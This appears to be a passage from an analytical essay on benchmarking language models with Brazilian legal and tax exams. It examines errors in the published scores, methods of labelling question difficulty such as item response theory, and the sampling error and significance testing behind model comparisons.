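Some of the odd results may be mistakes. The clearest is in the index for ENAM. Caparroz and colleagues printed the same table, with values identical to two decimal places, for both the federal judges' exams and ENAM. The ENAM copy ranks GPT-4o first and Mistral Large 2 fifth, although Claude had the highest score on both editions of ENAM and Mistral had the lowest on the second.

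The error does not seem to have affected the overall ranking. Mistral finished with 33 points, 32 of which came from its places in the other five careers. It must have received one point for ENAM, the score for last place, rather than the ten points for fifth.

The individual scores on the second ENAM are a more serious problem. Mistral got 17% of the easy questions right, less than the 20% expected from guessing, but 43% of the difficult ones. Its total was 18 correct answers out of 80, compared with 33 on the first ENAM. Sabiá-3 dropped from 51 correct answers to 23. Of the other twelve models, eleven improved on the second exam and one got the same score, so the second exam was probably easier. One capable model might still do badly on it, but two models falling almost to the level of guessing suggests a mistake in recording or marking their answers.

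A separate test makes Sabiá-3's score look even less likely. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Sabiá-3 Technical Report*, also used ENAM questions, and their results for the foreign models are close to those from the two editions above:

| Model | Caparroz and colleagues, both editions | Abonizio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 75% |
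| Sabiá-3 | 46% | 71% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams did not use exactly the same exam papers, and Abonizio and colleagues work for Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiá-3. Still, if both teams had marked the fourth model's answers correctly, it would be odd for their scores to differ by 24 points for that model but by no more than three for each of the others.

One possible cause is an error in using the answer key. The Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV) wrote both the tax auditor exam and ENAM. It printed the auditor exam in four versions with the questions in different orders, and each version has its own key. According to FGV's *Comunicado* (2023), question 21 in the first version is question 24, 20 or 25 in the others. Checking a model's answers against the wrong version's key would produce a score of around 20%, however good the model was. Pasting a column of answers one row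 too low would have the same effect. Nobody has shown that either error happened.

The exams for judges also have suspiciously low scores. Nemotron 340B got 27 of 100 questions right on both the TRF3 and TRF4 exams but 58 on the TRF1 exam. Grok-2 got 22 on the TRF3 exam and 53 on the TRF1 exam. If answers are marked almost at random, a model will do about equally well on easy and difficult questions, so bad marking could explain some of the lack of a gap between them on the TRF3 exam. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o got 76% on that exam, too high a score to come from a wrong answer key, and its accuracy was still almost the same on easy questions (78%) as on difficult ones (75%). On the TRF1 exam, where the order was reversed, most of the scores look normal.

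Questions that the examiners annulled are a smaller problem. Candidates get credit for an annulled question whatever they answered, and Caparroz and colleagues gave the models the same credit. FGV's official key, *Gabarito definitivo da prova aplicada no dia 19/03/2023* (2023), lists questions 21 and 22 as annulled in the first version of the auditor exam's 80-question session. Every model therefore got two points there whatever it answered, which raises the percentages a little but leaves Claude's lead of six questions unchanged.

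The text and the tables also disagree in several places:

- The text reports that no model passed the first ENAM and that Claude came closest with 61%, followed by GPT-4o and Amazônia AI with 56%. Those are their scores on the difficult questions alone. Claude's total was 76%, and the pass mark was 70%.
- The text names GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 37th bar exam and Sabiá-3 on the 32nd as the only failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 46 right on the 37th, when 40 was enough, and failed the 38th with 34. Reka Core, another of the models, failed the 34th with 37.
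- For the latest labour prosecutors' exam, the text gives 64% for Claude, 56% for GPT-4o and 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table has 66%, 58% and 36%. A constant difference of two suggests that the table includes two annulled questions and the text leaves them out.
- Several totals for the TRF1 and TRF3 exams differ by one or two between the main tables and the appendix.

The tables are probably more reliable than the text, since the percentages for the two groups usually add up to the totals. None of these discrepancies affects the tax auditor counts, which are consistent for all 14 models in both sessions. In those counts, Grok-2 has the same scores as Perplexity AI, a service that draws on several models, on both easy and difficult questions in both sessions. This may be a coincidence, because two models with the same total will often have the same split. The researchers kept spreadsheets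 of every answer, which would show whether it is, but their appendix has only totals and percentages.

Some of the exams may also have been in the models' training data. Caparroz and colleagues think Sabiá-3 was probably trained on the bar exam and ENAM. They cite Abonizio and colleagues, who used those exams as tests and give mid-2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge. The first ENAM took place later, in April 2024. The tax auditor exam is more likely to have been in the training data, because it took place in March 2023, before the knowledge limits that Abonizio and colleagues give for Sabiá-3, GPT-4o (October 2023) and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024). Both leading models could have been trained on the questions together with the official key.

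### The researchers' conclusions and the evidence for them

Caparroz and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the 14 models, and their tables support this well. It had or shared the highest total on 16 of the 20 exams. Correcting the faults above probably wouldn't change that, because most of them concern lower-ranked models. The main exception is the TRF3 exam, where Claude got 53 questions right and GPT-4o got 76. GPT-4o did not beat Claude by more than four questions on any other exam, so the TRF3 result is also worth checking.

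They also conclude that models do worse on more specific questions, especially those that depend on case law, minor regulations or regional laws. They attribute this to training data that is mostly in English and call for more Brazilian data. The relatively good results of Sabiá-3, which came fourth overall and second on the labour prosecutors' exams, fit this explanation, but the three models ranked above it overall were all foreign. No two models in the study differed only in how much Brazilian text they were trained on, so the tables can't separate the effect of training data from that of other differences between the models.

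Caparroz and colleagues write that Claude and GPT-4o would have come first in the tax auditor competition, because both got more multiple-choice questions right than the top candidate. But in the final official ranking, Receita Federal's *Edital nº 1/2023-RFB, de 18 de dezembro de 2023* (2023), the winner has 156 points. The multiple-choice questions were worth only 140, so the ranking must include marks from another part of the competition. The researchers did not test the models on the written part.

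The researchers say very little about easy and difficult questions. Their fullest comment is on the latest labour prosecutors' exam, where they note that models did worse on the difficult questions and Claude led on both groups. They call Claude's performance the most consistent across legal areas and levels of difficulty. They never claim that the difficult questions measure reasoning, or that the split reveals an ability that the totals miss, so a reader who draws that conclusion from the tax auditor exam needs a separate argument for it.

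The appendix does support the weaker, descriptive claim, since Claude answered nine more of the 60 difficult tax auditor questions correctly than GPT-4o, and seven more than the next-best model. That would have been useful to someone choosing a model for similar questions in late 2024. For legal questions in general, Claude's higher total score on most of the exams was probably the better guide, because it led on difficult questions in some exams but not in others.

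## Who decides that a question is difficult

The Brazilian labels come from people's answers, so they support conclusions about models only if models find the same questions difficult. Researchers also label questions in other ways, and each kind of label measures something different:

| Label | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | Fewer than half of a website's users got the question right | How one group of people did |
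| Expert judgement or exam tier | A lecturer marks the question "hard" | How difficult a specialist expects people to find it |
| Model error rate | At most two of 14 models got it right | How one group of models did |
| Text features | The question has long sentences | The wording, whoever answers |

### Human error rates

In educational testing, the share of people who answer a question correctly is called its facility (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*). Facility depends on who answers the question as well as on the question itself. On the website that Caparroz and colleagues used, anyone can try any exam, and people who practise for the judges' exams have probably studied longer than people who practise for the bar exam. So a judges' question that 55% of users get right, and that therefore counts as easy,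 may be harder than a bar question that 45% get right. Some users may also have looked up the answer or seen the question before.

The cut-off at 50% loses information too. A question that 49% of users got right is in the same group as one that 10% got right, while a question that 51% got right is in the other group.

Controlled trials give better figures for difficulty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had tried. Such figures leave little doubt about how difficult a question is for medical students, but how difficult it is for a model remains uncertain.

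### Expert judgement and exam tiers

Experts often disagree about difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated 200 medical questions as easy, medium or hard. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When the same physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, their agreement averaged 0.60.

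Averaging several ratings removes some of the noise. Across the full set of 3,800 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 76% right in the lowest of four difficulty bands and 47% in the highest, although most questions had ratings from only two or three physicians. However, the physicians could see five models' answers while rating each question. Conflicting answers may have made a question look harder, so the ratings were not fully independent of the errors they predicted.

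An exam tier is a cruder label, because it gives every question in an exam the same difficulty. DISC-Law-Eval, a Chinese legal benchmark, works this way. Its makers, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DISC-LawLLM*, collected questions from six exams and question banks and graded each source as Hard, Normal or Easy. An easy question from the national judicial exam therefore counts as hard. Some questions have a single correct option and others have several. The table shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo did, with the exams in each tier combined in proportion to their size:

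| Tier | Sources | Questions | Share with several answers | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Judicial, patent agent and accountancy exams | 1,711 | 50% | 38% | 14% |
| Normal | Postgraduate entrance exam | 407 | 21% | 51% | 29% |
| Easy | Public service exam, basic law question bank | 445 | 0% | 54% | none |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 54% on the Easy tier and 26% on the Hard tier, a gap of 28 points. On single-answer questions alone, the gap was 16 points. The other 12 points came from the format, because half of the Hard questions required the model to find every correct option and none of the Easy ones did.

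The tiers also differ in subject. About 42% of the Hard questions came from the exams for patent agents and accountants. DISC-LawLLM, a model that Yue and colleagues trained on Chinese legal text, scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the single-answer questions of the judicial exam (42.1% to 36.5%) and the patent exam, but lower on the accountancy exam (39.6% to 42.1%). All three exams are in the Hard tier, so which model does better on "hard" questions depends on how many of them are about accountancy.

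Researchers still use DISC-Law-Eval, but they don't always report results by difficulty tier. In *LRAS*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to search for legal sources and reported one overall score for each. The training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 67% to 76%. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 34% of all the questions correctly.

### Features of the text

Labels based on a question's wording are easy to compute and need no test-takers. Readability formulas, for example, use sentence and word length. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, applied two such formulas to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They split each dataset into an easier and a harder half and tested ten models on both. In seven of the eight comparisons, the models did better on the half labelled harder. Long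 questions may contain more clues, and a short question can ask for a very obscure fact.

Mozafari and colleagues got better results by asking a model to list wrong answers and rate how plausible each one was. They labelled a question difficult if many wrong answers seemed about equally plausible. The ten models did worse on the harder half of each of the four datasets, but this label depends on a model's judgement as well as on the text.

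The length of the correct answer is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared it with how difficult questions were for models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation was 0.56 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but −0.17 on an extended version of the science test GPQA.

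### Item response theory

The simplest label based on models' answers is the share of models that get a question wrong. It can mislead when different models have answered different questions. Suppose half of a group of strong models fail question X and half of a group of weak models fail question Y. Both questions have a failure rate of 50%, but X is harder.

Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by estimating the models' abilities at the same time as the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

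P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards 0% as difficulty increases. At the start, researchers know only which answers were right. A computer program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no probability, so researchers have to choose a zero point, often the average ability.

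If the strong models have an ability of 2 and the weak ones 0, question X gets a difficulty of 2 and question Y a difficulty of 0. To put both groups on one scale, the program also needs some questions that both groups answered.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which is how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, the probability that even a very weak test-taker answers correctly:

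P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with a difficulty of 1, the three versions give these probabilities:

| Ability | One parameter | Two parameters (a = 2) | Three parameters (a = 2, c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 90% |

Doubling the discrimination widens the gap between the weakest and strongest test-takers from 46 points to 76. Allowing for guessing among five options raises all three probabilities, with the largest increase for the weakest test-taker.

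Another objection to the raw failure rate is that it gives every model's answer the same weight. *RIDE* (2025), a study of competition mathematics, uses item response theory (IRT) for this reason. But one-parameter IRT doesn't solve the problem. If every model has answered every question, the difficulty estimates depend only on how many models got each question right, so they rank the questions in the same order as the failure rates. Two-parameter IRT also takes account of which models failed. If weak models get a question right as often as strong ones, it gives the question a low discrimination, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key.

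The extra parameters are harder to estimate. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions to the answers of about 100 models. The more complex versions usually fitted the answers better. But when Dhar and colleagues used each version to choose the most informative half of a general-knowledge test, the simplest version best preserved the full test's ranking of models. For models not used in the fitting, the correlation with the full ranking was 1.00 with one parameter, 0.83 with two and 0.69 with three. A legal exam taken by 14 models provides far less data, so the one-parameter version is probably the only practical choice.

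In theory, IRT difficulty does not depend on who took the test, which is one reason testers prefer it to facility. This holds only if a single ability explains everyone's answers. If two models have the same ability but one has read more Brazilian case law, they will fail different questions, and the difficulty estimates will depend on how many models of each kind took the test. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, cites a comparison of models descended from Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions were much easier for one family than the other, even when models from the two families had the same total score.

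Translation also changes difficulty. Dhar and colleagues used the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the average correlation between two languages' difficulty estimates was only 0.50. The average correlation for discrimination was about 0.10. Difficulty estimates for an English translation of a Brazilian exam might therefore be a poor guide to the Portuguese original.

### Agreement between people and models

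Most comparisons find a loose match between the questions that are difficult for people and those that are difficult for models. In the largest study with good data on people, Li and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model to the actual answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting difficulties with results from human test-takers. The correlation was 0.13 on the medical licensing questions, and between 0.30 and 0.39 on an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test.

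The medical questions were too easy for most of the models. At least nine in ten models correctly answered 76% of the questions, and 70% of the third that students found hardest. In each of the four tests, no more than 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people were answered wrongly by most of the models. In these tests, a human label of "easy" therefore reliably applied to models too, but a label of "difficult" often did not. The Brazilian exams were harder for the models of late 2024, so people and models may agree better there.

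Some tasks have items that are easy for people and hard for models. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players form words from seven letters. They compared the success rates of 10,000 solvers per puzzle with the results of 39 model versions from three families. The correlation between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Between 83% and 91% of solvers found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", but 94% to 98% of the model versions missed them. Tuck and Verma suggest that models tend to overlook words with unusual spellings. The solvers could use hints, which may have raised their success rates, and finding words is quite different from choosing among exam options.

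*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) contains 154 questions from university computer science exams, which the lecturers who taught the courses labelled easy, medium or hard. The lecturers also marked the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Students and the weaker models, including GPT-3.5, did better on the easier questions, but the two strongest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V, did better on the harder ones.

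Across questions, each model's marks had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with the students' average marks. Dinh and colleagues suggest that some easy questions reappear every year, so students can learn a method for them that the models have never seen. Some easy questions also required mathematics, at which these models were weak, while some hard ones required long written answers. Only 32 questions were hard, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result. Still, the result shows that a model can do worse on easy questions than on hard ones even when the exam's writers label the difficulty.

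Kordi and colleagues had far more models but weaker evidence about people. They used existing results from 4,354 to 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted the one-parameter model to each benchmark separately. On ARC, the set of school science questions, the questions' difficulty for models correlated only weakly with school grade, experts' ratings and the type of thinking each question requires. *RIDE* found a stronger correlation, −0.52, between the difficulty levels that people had given 2,000 competition problems and the accuracy of 35 models. The correlation is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises. Neither study measured how many people got each question wrong.

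Two sets of difficulty labels with a correlation of about 0.3 can disagree on many questions. Suppose an exam is split into an easy half and a difficult half, once by people's results and once by models' results, and the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.3. Then 35% of the questions that are difficult for people are easy for models. The models' average accuracy will still be lower on the half that is difficult for people, so a lower average doesn't show that the label is right for any particular question.

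This matters for the tax auditor exam. Its labels work for the groups as a whole, unlike those of two of the exams for federal judges. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by only nine questions in the difficult group, and the published totals can't show whether some or all of those nine were easy for most models.

### Predicted difficulty

All the results above come from models' actual answers. Some researchers instead ask a model to predict how difficult people will find a question, which is a different ability from answering it. Li and colleagues gave 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked them to predict its difficulty. The average correlation with human difficulty was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 got 0.34. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) examined a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 was again the best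 predictor, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

On each of the four tests Li and colleagues used, the correlation between models' actual errors and human difficulty is within about 0.03 of the average correlation for the models' predictions. Only the best predictors do clearly better than the errors. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that errors match human difficulty even less well than predictions do.

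A model's predictions of difficulty are also a poor guide to its own mistakes. Li and colleagues took pairs of questions, one that a model got wrong and one that it got right, and found that on average the model had rated the one it got wrong as more difficult in 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. So when a model sorts an exam into easy and difficult questions, its labels don't reliably show which questions are difficult for people or for the model itself.

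Säuberli and colleagues used a measure between these two, the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. They tested 18 open models on 1,053 questions from school tests and English exams. On one set of English reading questions, the correlation between this probability and the share of people who answered correctly ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other correlations were weaker, and on some history questions for fourth-graders, the models assigned a higher probability to the correct option when the question was harder for people.

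### Choosing hard questions from models' failures

Using model error rates to label difficulty avoids the mismatch between people and models, but it biases the ranking when the same answers are used to label the questions and rank the models. Suppose models A and B each have a 60% chance of answering any of 100 equally difficult questions correctly, and luck decides which ones. If A gets 40 wrong and those are labeled "hard", A scores 0% on the hard questions and B scores about 60%, although the models are equally good. A would also get about 60% if it answered those 40 questions again. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results picked because they were extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

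CMiLBench, a current benchmark that tests models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, has this problem. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the benchmark's questions with a fixed right answer into five levels by how many of 14 models answered correctly, and evaluates the same 14 models. At most two models answered each "Very Hard" question correctly, so the models' average accuracy on that level cannot exceed about 14%, while on the "Very Easy" level it cannot be lower than about 86%. Accuracy would fall steeply from "Very Easy" to "Very Hard" even if luck had decided every answer.

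When a panel of models decides, each member's own answers can still lower its score. Suppose that a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than two of four models answer it correctly, and that model A is one of the four. If none of the other three gets the question right, it stays whatever A answers. If two or three of them do, it is removed. If exactly one does, the question stays if A is wrong and is removed if A is right. A's vote can therefore only add questions that A got wrong and remove questions that A got right. In the study of benchmark rankings, Li proves that a panel member would have scored at least as high on the resulting set of questions if an outside model had voted in its place. The proof assumes that the answers used for voting are also the ones scored. With a larger panel, fewer questions usually depend on one vote.

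In practice this penalty may be too small to change many rankings. Li studied MMLU-Pro, whose makers had removed questions that enough models on a panel answered correctly. On the questions kept from the older test MMLU, most of the unexpected changes in ranking involved models that scored close to chance, or descendants of Llama 2, a family that held half of the panel's votes. Li did not establish that any of the panel's models had switched places with an unrelated one.

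Filtering against a single model can do more damage. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets against each of 18 models, removing the examples that model found easy. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking changed depending on which model was used to filter, and models built on the same base as that model did much worse. Filtering also kept an unusually large share of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the "hard" examples may simply have had doubtful answers.

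A filter designed against one model does not necessarily work against another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions selected so that Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance when it saw only the answer options. GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, answered 52% of the questions correctly.

### Separate models and separate runs

The best remedy is to label the questions with models that are not in the ranking. Clark and colleagues in effect did this when they built ARC's Challenge Set from questions that two simple programs got wrong, since nobody was interested in ranking those programs. Kordi and colleagues tested their labels on the Qwen3 models, which had not been used for labelling. These models' accuracy fell steadily across ten groups of increasingly difficult questions. Difficulty measured on some models can therefore carry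 over to new ones, at least when thousands of models supply the labels.

The labelling models should not be closely related to the ranked models. Li simulated panels for BigCodeBench, a programming test, and found that when half the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line were at a slight disadvantage even though they were not on the panel. The labelling models should also be about as able as the ranked models. If they are much weaker, they will fail many questions that are easy for the ranked models, and if they are much stronger, they will fail too few questions to separate the easy ones from the difficult ones.

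For the tax auditor exam, this would mean relabelling the questions using the other models' answers before comparing Claude with GPT-4o. There are 12 other models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini also come from OpenAI, and Perplexity AI may have used one of the two models being compared. The remaining nine could provide a rough label. If Claude kept most of its lead on the questions labelled difficult this way, the use of a human label would no longer be a serious objection. Caparroz and colleagues have the answers in their spreadsheets, so this check would take little work.

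If no other models are available, researchers can use one set of runs to label the questions and another to score the models. In the example of A and B, a second run would bring A back to about 60%. But a second run is not as good as separate models, because it removes only the effect of luck. If A failed some questions because it lacked a particular piece of knowledge, it will probably fail them again. On BigCodeBench, Li found that panel members were still at a disadvantage when they answered the selected questions in a different prompt format.

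### When a human label is the right one

Human difficulty is the right measure when the comparison is with people. A company that makes study software may want to know whether a model can explain the questions that its users get wrong. Those users' error rates identify the relevant questions, whether or not other models get them wrong. Difficulty labels based on models' results could leave out the most useful questions, because a question that most students fail and most models pass would count as easy.

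Dinh and colleagues compared models with students on university exams. Claude 3 Opus averaged 59% and the students averaged 45%. The two strongest models had their largest lead over the students on the hard questions. This result is useful to lecturers who want to know which exam questions still test students' own work.

Comparing a model with human candidates requires results from people who sat the exam. Users of a practice website choose their own questions and may never have sat it. The examiners' records of how many candidates got each question right would be a better source.

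## Sampling error in small sets of difficult questions

On the tax auditor exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 46 of the 60 difficult questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 37. Another 60 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the draw and its accuracy on the whole pool. For a score p on n questions, it is

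standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score lands within two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) of the accuracy on the whole pool.

Splitting an exam makes the standard error larger because each part has fewer questions. Claude's 84% on all 140 questions has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and its 77% on the 60 difficult ones has a standard error of 5.5. Part of the increase comes from the lower score. The standard error grows with p × (1 − p), where p is the score, and this product is largest at 50%. Scores on difficult questions are usually closer to 50%.

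The Brazilian bar exams have only 10 to 26 difficult questions each, so one answer moves a score by 4 to 10 points. On the 35th exam, Claude got six of the ten difficult questions right and GPT-4o got four. Claude's 20-point lead has a standard error of 22 points.

According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for calculating error bars, researchers have mostly reported scores without them. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

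### The lead and the reversal on the tax auditor exam

If only the totals are available, the standard error of one model's lead over another is

standard error of the lead = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' own standard errors. This is the unpaired formula, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. For the difficult tax auditor questions it gives √(5.5² + 6.3²), or 8.3 points.

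| Claude's lead over GPT-4o | Points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 140 questions | 4.3 | 4.6 | −4.7 to 13.2 |
| 80 easy questions | −3.75 | 4.3 | −12.2 to 4.7 |
| 60 difficult questions | 15 | 8.3 | −1.3 to 31.3 |
| Difficult lead minus easy lead | 18.75 | 9.4 | 0.4 to 37.1 |

The 15-point lead is 1.8 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

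The last row is a difference of differences. It measures how much one model's lead over the other changes from easy to difficult questions, so it is the right number for testing whether difficulty affects the comparison. Its standard error is larger than that of either lead because it combines the errors of four scores. The change is 2.0 standard errors from zero, which is just significant at the 5% level.

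However, a difference of differences above zero doesn't establish a reversal, because it would also be above zero if Claude led on both groups but by more on the difficult questions. A reversal requires GPT-4o to be really better on the easy questions, and the evidence for that is a lead of three questions, which is less than one standard error.

### Why a paired test is better

Both models answered the same questions, which the unpaired formula does not take into account. If the exam happened to contain unusually hard questions, both scores would fall, and the lead would change less than either score. A paired test uses the difference between the models on each question, so this shared effect cancels out. Miller recommends it whenever possible, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise favours pairwise comparisons with an interval around each difference.

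The usual choice for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, one of several that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists for comparing models. The test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one.

On the difficult tax auditor questions, Claude must have won nine more of these tosses than GPT-4o. The totals do not show how many there were. They fit anything from 9 wins to 0 up to 23 wins to 14, and the p-value depends heavily on which it was:

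| Only Claude right | Only GPT-4o right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 13 | 4 | 4.9% |
| 14 | 5 | 6.4% |
| 23 | 14 | 19% |

So the lead is significant on this test only if GPT-4o correctly answered at most four of the difficult questions that Claude missed. The spreadsheets of Caparroz and colleagues would show whether it did, which is a good reason to publish every answer, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* recommends.

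Without the answers, we can make only a rough guess at the paired standard errors. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a lead is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two equally accurate models, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their answers. With that correlation, the standard error of Claude's 15-point lead would fall from 8.3 points to 5.9, and that of the difference of differences from 9.4 to 6.7. Both results would then be significant. Wang's finding may not hold for Brazilian legal exams, but the paired test would probably give stronger evidence in Claude's favour than the unpaired one.

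Related questions, by contrast, increase sampling error. If five questions concern one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for such clusters, and on DROP, a reading test, they were three times the ordinary ones. The tax auditor exam includes Portuguese and English language questions, some of which may share a text.

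### Fourteen models and twenty exams

These p-values assume that someone chose the exam and the two models before seeing any results. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so 20 exams give 1,820 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about 91 of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Reversals are even easier to get by chance. If two models are equally good on both groups of questions, the one that leads on one group will trail on the other about half the time when there are no ties. Claude and GPT-4o tied on one group in two of the ten bar exams and reversed in five of the other eight, compared with the four expected by chance.

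On the tax auditor exam, 11 of the 91 pairs reversed. In ten of them, the lead on the difficult questions was only one or two answers. In the other, Claude and GPT-4o, it was larger. That reversal stands out because it is the most extreme, and a result picked for that reason is likely to be partly due to luck.

Claude and GPT-4o were the two highest-ranked models, so they are a natural pair to compare, and the fairest correction for multiple comparisons is probably one that covers only the 20 exams. Measured in standard errors, the tax auditor exam has the largest difference of differences of the 20. If difficulty didn't affect the gap between the models on any exam, the largest of the 20 values would still reach 2.0 about 60% of the time. With the paired standard error guessed above, the tax auditor value would be 2.8, and at least one of the 20 exams would reach that by chance about 9%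 of the time. The missing answers therefore matter a good deal, though even 9% is above the 5% threshold.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method that limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With 20 tests, that threshold is 0.25%, although a larger p-value can pass if enough of the others are small too. None of the 20 unpaired differences between Claude and GPT-4o passes. The paper applied the correction only to its main tests and labelled the others exploratory. A split by difficulty that nobody planned in advance is also exploratory.

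### The bar exams combined

One way to reduce sampling error is to combine small sets. The ten bar exams have 800 questions in total, 165 difficult and 630 easy. The other five appear to be in neither group, and the totals fit if every model received credit for them. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and match both models' totals on every exam.

| Ten bar exams | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude's lead | Standard error (unpaired) |
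|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 545 of 630 (86.5%) | 537 of 630 (85.2%) | 1.3 points | 2.0 |
| Difficult | 126 of 165 (76.4%) | 122 of 165 (73.9%) | 2.4 points | 4.8 |

In the combined bar exams, the reversal disappears, and Claude is slightly ahead on both groups of questions. The difference of differences is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 5.1 and a 95% interval from about −9 to 11. This is evidence against a difference on these exams as large as the 18.75 points on the tax auditor exam.

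The exams themselves may explain why the two results differ. The tax auditor exam covers accounting, statistics and economics as well as law, while the bar exam covers only legal subjects and is easier for both models. But the difference between the results is 17.6 points with a standard error of 10.7, so it could also be due to chance.

Adding the other ten exams brings the total to nearly 500 difficult questions and about 1,330 easy ones. Claude's lead is then 4.8 points on each group. Without the TRF3 exam for federal judges, where Claude's score was suspiciously low, the lead is 5.9 points on the easy questions and 8.1 on the difficult ones. The difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of 3.6. Opposite patterns in such different exams could cancel out when combined, but the combined results give no sign that Claude had an extra advantage on difficult questions in general.

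### Error bars for small sets

The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, works badly when there are few questions. On the first ENAM, GPT-3.5 Turbo got one of the 18 difficult questions right. The usual interval runs from −5% to 16%, even though accuracy can't be negative. If the model had got none right, the formula would have given a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain.

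Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers thousands of times to see how much the score varies, was also unreliable on small sets. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which shifts the centre towards 50% and stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of one correct answer in 18, the Wilson interval is 1% to 26%. That includes the 20% expected from guessing, so the score does not show that the model did worse than guessing.

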